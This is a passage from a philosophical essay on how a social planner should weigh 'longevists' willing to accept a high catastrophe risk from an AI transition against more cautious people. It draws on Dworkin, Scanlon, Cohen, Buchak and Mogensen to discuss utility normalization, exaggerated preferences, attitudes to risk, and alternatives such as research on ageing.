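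The 990 ordinary members could make the same charge against the unnormalized sum. In that sum, the distance from the best outcome to the worst counts as 50 for each of them and 1,400 for each longevist. If the scales are only a convention, the sum discounts ordinary people by a factor of 28, just as normalizing discounts longevists.

But people probably don't always have the same amount at stake. When a devoted pianist and someone who rarely listens to music both go deaf, most people are sure that the pianist loses more, even without knowing what gambles either would accept. Equal scaling rules out such judgments, because it gives someone who finds nearly every outcome tolerable the same utility range as someone who cares intensely about the choice. A longevist can fairly object that it avoids the difficulty of comparing people's stakes by falsely assuming they are equal.

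She still has to show that the true comparison favours her. If everyone enjoyed the extra centuries equally, she would gain no more happiness than her neighbours, so her larger gain must come from wanting those centuries more. The legal philosopher Dworkin (1981), in *What Is Equality?*, distinguishes how much someone wants to go on living from how valuable he thinks his life is. A man may want more time because he considers his life a failure so far, or because he fears death.

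Dworkin also imagines Jack and Jill, who have equal wealth, enjoy their days equally and do equally well at their work. Jack believes that with unlimited resources he could discover the origin of the universe, so he thinks his life is only a small fraction as good as it could be. Jill has no comparable dream and thinks her life is fairly close to the best possible for her. Dworkin sees no reason to take money from Jill and give it to Jack, because they differ in their fantasies and not in how their lives are going. A longevist and her neighbour differ in much the same way while they live out the same 40 years.

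Dworkin thinks lives should be compared by what people can reasonably regret, which includes missing a normal span of life but not missing the lifespan of Methuselah. This seems to count against longevists, though Dworkin was writing about how to share out resources at a time when nobody could offer anyone Methuselah's lifespan. If AI could offer it, missing it might become a reasonable regret. He also argues that nobody can tell which regrets are reasonable without first knowing what each person is entitled to. A longevist can reasonably regret that society turned down a 30% risk only if she was entitled to have everyone else run it, which is the question in dispute.

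### A monument and a decent diet

Even if a longevist could prove that her gain was 28 times her neighbour's, the planner might deny that it should count 28 times as much. In *Preference and urgency*, Scanlon (1975) distinguishes subjective standards, which compare benefits solely by people's preferences, from objective ones. He thinks we use objective standards when we judge how urgent somebody's claim is. In a passage that Bruenig quotes and disputes on his blog, Scanlon describes a man who would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god. The man may have some claim to other people's help with the monument, but it need not be as strong as his claim to help in getting enough to eat, even if both required the same sacrifice from the helpers.

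A longevist's readiness to run a 97% risk, like the man's readiness to go hungry, shows how much a long life matters to her but not how much other people owe her. If Scanlon is right, the premise that a good should count in proportion to its size is false whenever "size" means strength of preference.

This disagreement is old. Two quotations at the front of the collection *Preferences* take opposite sides. John Rawls says, "Desires and wants, however intense, are not by themselves reasons in matters of justice." William James suggests that any creature's demand, however slight, deserves satisfaction for its own sake. Scanlon himself says the reasons for relying on objective standards seem inconclusive and possibly circular, so a planner can reject proportionality but can't claim to have refuted it.

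Expensive tastes are the other well-known counterexample. Dworkin's man with champagne tastes needs more money than a beer drinker to be equally satisfied, and most people don't think he should get it. As with longevists, other people would bear the burden of satisfying his unusual want. But the comparison is imperfect, because he gets little satisfaction from each extra dollar. A planner who maximized total satisfaction would give him less than the beer drinker, but would give a longevist nearly everything.

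Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, compares two people who both need twice the usual resources to be as well off as others. One buys his food at Fortnum's, an expensive London shop, because he can't be bothered to walk to the street market. The other needs kidney dialysis. Cohen thinks making others pay for the shopper's waste exploits them, whereas the patient is unlucky, so he distinguishes the two cases by choice and luck. According to Cohen, Scanlon thinks a chosen taste has no claim on others because it is peripheral or idiosyncratic, and the choice matters only as a sign of this.

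Longevists do fairly well on both tests. Few people choose to want a long life. Surveys also suggest the wish is common, although they provide little evidence of how much risk people would accept for it.

### Is survival a luxury?

A longevist can add that her request is more like asking for dialysis than for champagne. Bostrom points out that disease, ageing and other causes kill about 170,000 people every day, and that the old and the gravely ill have little time left. Few interests are more urgent than staying alive, and if her dying at 40 would count as an emergency, it is hard to see why her dying at 90 shouldn't.

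The problem with this answer is that it makes everyone's claim equally urgent. All 1,000 people in the example will die without the AI transition, and all would die sooner in a catastrophe. An objective standard therefore gives the ten longevists no more weight than the other people, however much more they want to live.

Weighting years by urgency also doesn't guarantee caution. Suppose a planner counts each of the next 40 years as 1 and every later year as a tenth, because living to an ordinary age is more urgent than living beyond it. The status quo is worth 40 to each person and success is worth 40 + 136 = 176, so society's cutoff is 77%. If later years count a hundredth each, the cutoff is 25%. With the first weighting, society would run a 50% risk that 990 of its members reject. Weighting by urgency removes the longevists' special influence, but the planner still has to decide how urgent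 a four-hundredth year is, and has no survey or theory that could settle it.

Asking for help also differs from asking others to share a danger. A kidney patient may have a strong claim to her neighbours' money, but she has a much weaker claim, if any, that they undergo an operation with a 30% death rate so that she can be treated. Bostrom's heart patient risks only his own life in surgery, whereas longevists can't have their operation unless everybody else has it too.

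### Sincerity and exaggeration

A value doesn't deserve full weight just because it is sincere. Dworkin would ignore a racist's wish that black people have less than white people, because a society that treats people as equals rejects what the racist wants. He says explicitly that his reason is not that the racist must be insincere, unreflective or wicked. Cohen, following Rawls, likewise gives no weight to the pleasure of discriminating against others. But that reason doesn't apply to longevists, who take no satisfaction in other people's danger and would gladly live long without endangering anyone.

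A better reason for limiting them is that other people would exaggerate their values if there were no limit. Suppose everyone reports their own utilities to the planner and the risk is 30%. A man who values the status quo at 40 and success at 60 would gain 2 from going ahead, while the other 999 people would lose 5 each, or 4,995 in total. If he claims that success is worth 7,200 to him, his recorded gain becomes 5,000 and society goes ahead. One of his neighbours can reverse this by claiming that catastrophe would be worth −20 to her instead of 0, which raises the total loss to 5,001. He can then reverse it again by claiming 8,000, so the decision depends on who reports last.

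A planner might catch him by offering him other gambles and finding that he turns down risks he claims to welcome. He can cheat more safely by multiplying all his utilities by 2,500, so that the status quo is worth 100,000 to him and success 150,000. His recorded gain is again 5,000. Because the new numbers imply exactly the same choices as the old ones, no planner could catch him from his choices, and it isn't even clear that he has lied.

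Normalizing makes that second trick useless, because the planner rescales everyone anyway. It leaves people free to misreport their cutoffs. If everybody's range is 1 and everyone exaggerates as far as possible, people who favour going ahead at risk p claim that they would accept any risk, and each adds a gain of 1 − p. People who oppose it claim that they would accept none, and each adds a loss of p. If a share f of the population is in favour, society goes ahead when

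f × (1 − p) > (1 − f) × p

which simplifies to f > p. Suppose 31% of people have a cutoff of 35% and the rest have a cutoff of 5%. If they are all honest, society's cutoff is 14.3%. If they all exaggerate, it is 31%, and the minority can push through a 30% risk. That is a serious flaw, but it has a limit, and the bidding war over unnormalized utilities has none.

The planner might prefer to estimate how many people are lying. Suppose ten people say success is worth 1,400 to them, and the planner correctly believes that one is sincere and the other nine value success at 50. Crediting each of them with the average, 185, gives a cutoff of 22%, the same as if everyone had told the truth. The sincere longevist therefore loses nothing in this decision, although the planner appears to have discounted her value by 87%. The method fails once the liars expect it, because they can claim 14,000 next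 time.

If a limit depends on what people say, they can gain by exaggerating, so the planner needs one that doesn't, such as a fixed ceiling or equal ranges. A sincere longevist's values are then limited because other people might lie. The planner therefore has a reason for the limit beyond disliking the result, since the same problem would arise in a decision about parks or bus routes. This reason is practical and doesn't imply that the longevist's long life is worth less. It would not apply to a planner who could read minds. It also supports having some fixed limit but not any particular number, so a planner who sets a ceiling of 150 because it produces a preferred policy remains open to the charge.

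### Other values without limit

If the reason for a limit is that nobody's wishes should outweigh everyone else's, the limit must also apply to people the planner agrees with. Dworkin describes Charles, who cares overwhelmingly that no species should ever become extinct, though he didn't set out to acquire this view. If society builds a useful dam that wipes out a small fish, only a vast sum of public money would make up for his disappointment. Dworkin thinks Charles is entitled to an equal vote and an equal chance to argue his case. Officials might also weigh his disappointment by its intensity, and if many such decisions come up, the community might defer to him once. But they don't have to make him as satisfied as everyone else.

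People who dread human extinction are in a similar position, and so are many religious people. Suppose ten believers think that abolishing natural death would be sacrilege and give success a utility of −1 million. Here is society's cutoff when ten of the 1,000 people are unusual in one of three ways:

| Ten unusual people | No limit | Ceiling of 150 | Ceiling of 150 and floor of −150 | Equal ranges |
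|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value success at 1 million | 99.6% | 21.6% | 21.6% | 20.8% |
| Value catastrophe at −1 million | 0.1% | 0.1% | 19.4% | 19.8% |
| Value success at −1 million | Never goes ahead | Never goes ahead | 16.7% | 19.2% |

A ceiling alone restrains only longevists. Without any limit, the believers would stop the AI transition even if it carried no risk. A planner who restrained longevists but not the other two groups could fairly be called arbitrary.

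Some philosophers would defend unequal treatment on the ground that suffering has no natural limit and happiness may have one. Dworkin's own distinctions point the other way. He separates personal preferences, which concern someone's own life and circumstances, from impersonal ones, such as Charles's, and argues that a government has a duty to make people equal only in their personal situation. A longevist's wish to live is personal. Dread of human extinction is mostly impersonal, and so is horror at sacrilege. In the mixed society of longevists and people who dread extinction, counting only personal preferences would raise the cutoff from about 50% to 99.6%. (Dworkin was discussing how to distribute resources, and didn't propose this as a rule for adding up utilities.)

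People who dread extinction might reply that they are expressing a belief that future people matter, not a preference, and that the planner should act on this belief because it is true. This seems a better way to put their case. If future lives matter, they matter equally whether ten people care about them or ten million do, so the planner should count those lives once, directly, and not through the feelings of the people who worry about them. Religious believers can say the same about God. These claims then have to be judged by the arguments for them, not by how sincerely or intensely people hold them.

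### Respect for other people's attitudes to risk

A longevist could drop the claim about the size of her good and complain that the planner is overriding her attitude to risk. The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory in which such attitudes matter in their own right. On her view, a gamble between a bad and a good outcome is worth

bad + r(chance of good) × (good − bad)

where r is the person's risk function. If r leaves the chance unchanged, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person's r might square it, so that an 80% chance counts as 64%. That person cares three times as much about the worse half of the possibilities as about the better half. Buchak thinks it is reasonable to care up to about five times as much.

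If everyone squares the chance of success, an ordinary member's cutoff falls from 20% to 10.6% and a longevist's falls from 97% to 83%. When the planner adds up these risk-weighted utilities, society's cutoff falls from 37% to 20.6%. If longevists value success at a million, society's cutoff is still 94%, so caution about risk doesn't prevent domination.

Buchak argues that when we choose for someone else, we should use that person's attitude to risk if we know it, and otherwise assume the most cautious reasonable attitude. We don't know the attitudes of future people, so decisions that mainly affect them should be very cautious. Richard Pettigrew concluded from this that a very cautious planner who wants to maximize total welfare might prefer voluntary extinction, because humanity's survival is a gamble that could go terribly wrong.

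Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, objects that Buchak's principle covers choices made for one person, and that extending it to groups is harder than it looks. In his example, a planner draws one of 100 tickets and has to choose between two gambles that pay two people, Afryea and Beom-seok:

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
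| Gamble E | Afryea $1m, Beom-seok $0 | Afryea $5m, Beom-seok $1m | Afryea $0, Beom-seok $1m |
| Gamble F | Afryea $1m, Beom-seok $0 | Afryea $1m, Beom-seok $5m | Afryea $1m, Beom-seok $0 |

Both people are cautious and prefer F. It gives Afryea $1 million for certain, where E would leave her a 1% chance of nothing. It gives Beom-seok a 10% chance of $5 million, which he prefers to an 11% chance of $1 million. Yet whichever ticket is drawn, E and F pay out the same two prizes, though sometimes with the recipients swapped. A planner who adds up everyone's welfare within each outcome before considering the risk therefore sees no difference between the gambles, while a planner who first works out what each gamble is worth to each person and then adds those values chooses F.

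Mogensen thinks that respecting people's attitudes to risk means working person by person. On his view, consequentialists can't do this because they care only about how good the outcomes are, and the outcomes of E and F are equally good. Pettigrew replies that a planner owes people a justification only for the risk function, since other norms settle the probabilities and the values, so nobody has grounds for complaint if the risk function combines their attitudes fairly. Mogensen finds this unpersuasive because E and F come out equal under every risk function. A planner who picked E therefore could not defend the choice by citing Afryea's and Beom-seok's attitudes, and would have ignored what both wanted.

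Working person by person fails when the decision affects who will exist. If someone comes to exist in some outcomes and not in others, Mogensen argues, she has no level of welfare in the outcomes without her, so the gamble has no definite value for her. (Some philosophers would assign non-existence a welfare of zero. Mogensen finds this as hard to believe as the idea that logic has a temperature.)

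One possible repair is to value a gamble for each population that might exist, assuming that population does exist, and then apply the risk function again across the possible populations. Mogensen tests this on two gambles, suggested by Timothy Luke Williamson, that are identical except that the second adds a person with a life worth living in one outcome. The repaired rule values the first gamble at 6.67 and the second at 4.56. The extra person gives two outcomes the same population, so the rule merges them and penalizes the same risk twice. Mogensen says he knows of no rule that respects people's attitudes to risk when the population is fixed and also gives acceptable results when it varies.

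People alive today exist whichever way the AI decision goes, so a planner can use each person's own attitude to risk. This supports the longevists' objection when a cap would overrule a society made up entirely of them. On one account of paternalism that Mogensen discusses, it is paternalistic to act for another person's sake without treating her will as authoritative. A planner who refuses an 80% risk on behalf of 1,000 longevists does this. But a planner who refuses a 30% risk in the mixed society acts for the sake of the other 990 people, so the longevists can't call this paternalism. Respecting everyone's attitude also doesn't determine how much weight each person should get.

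Once we count future people, no known rule gives everyone the same respect. Mogensen thinks it would be reasonable to treat what we owe people who are certain to exist as one part of morality, and the effects on people who may never exist as a separate, impersonal part. A planner who took that view could count longevists' wishes in full and still decline to launch because a catastrophe would prevent all future lives.

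### Serving longevists without endangering others

Cryonics and research on ageing that doesn't depend on advanced AI would let longevists pursue longer lives without exposing everyone else to the risk. Growiec and Prettner support treating private and shared risks differently by quoting the economists Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson, who argue that evolution should favour more aversion to risks that strike everyone at once than to equal risks that strike people separately. If 1,000 people each take a separate 30% risk of death, about 700 survive, but if they share a single 30% risk, there is a 30% chance that they all die.

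Cryonics is a poor substitute from a longevist's own point of view. The forum post *Saying the quiet part out loud* considers the argument that preserving people until AI is certainly safe is worth more than a chance of safe AI within their lifetimes, and calls it very weak. At a 30% risk, launching gives a longevist 980 expected years. Relying on cryonics instead gives her 40 years plus some chance of 1,400 more, so she would need at least a 67% chance of revival to prefer it. If the chance of revival is 5%, her cutoff for acceptable risk falls only from 97% to 92%, and society's falls from 37% to 36%.

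Research on ageing would change society's decision more, because it would benefit everyone. Suppose it gave each person 20 extra years without AI, and the 990 valued them on the curve used earlier, which levels off at 50. The value they place on the status quo would rise from 40 to 45.5, and their own cutoff would fall from 20% to 9%, because they would have more to lose and less to gain. The longevists' cutoff would fall only from 97% to 96%. Society's would fall from 37% to 28%, so at a 30% risk it would now decline to launch. Each longevist could then expect 60 years, compared with 980 if the research had failed and society had launched.
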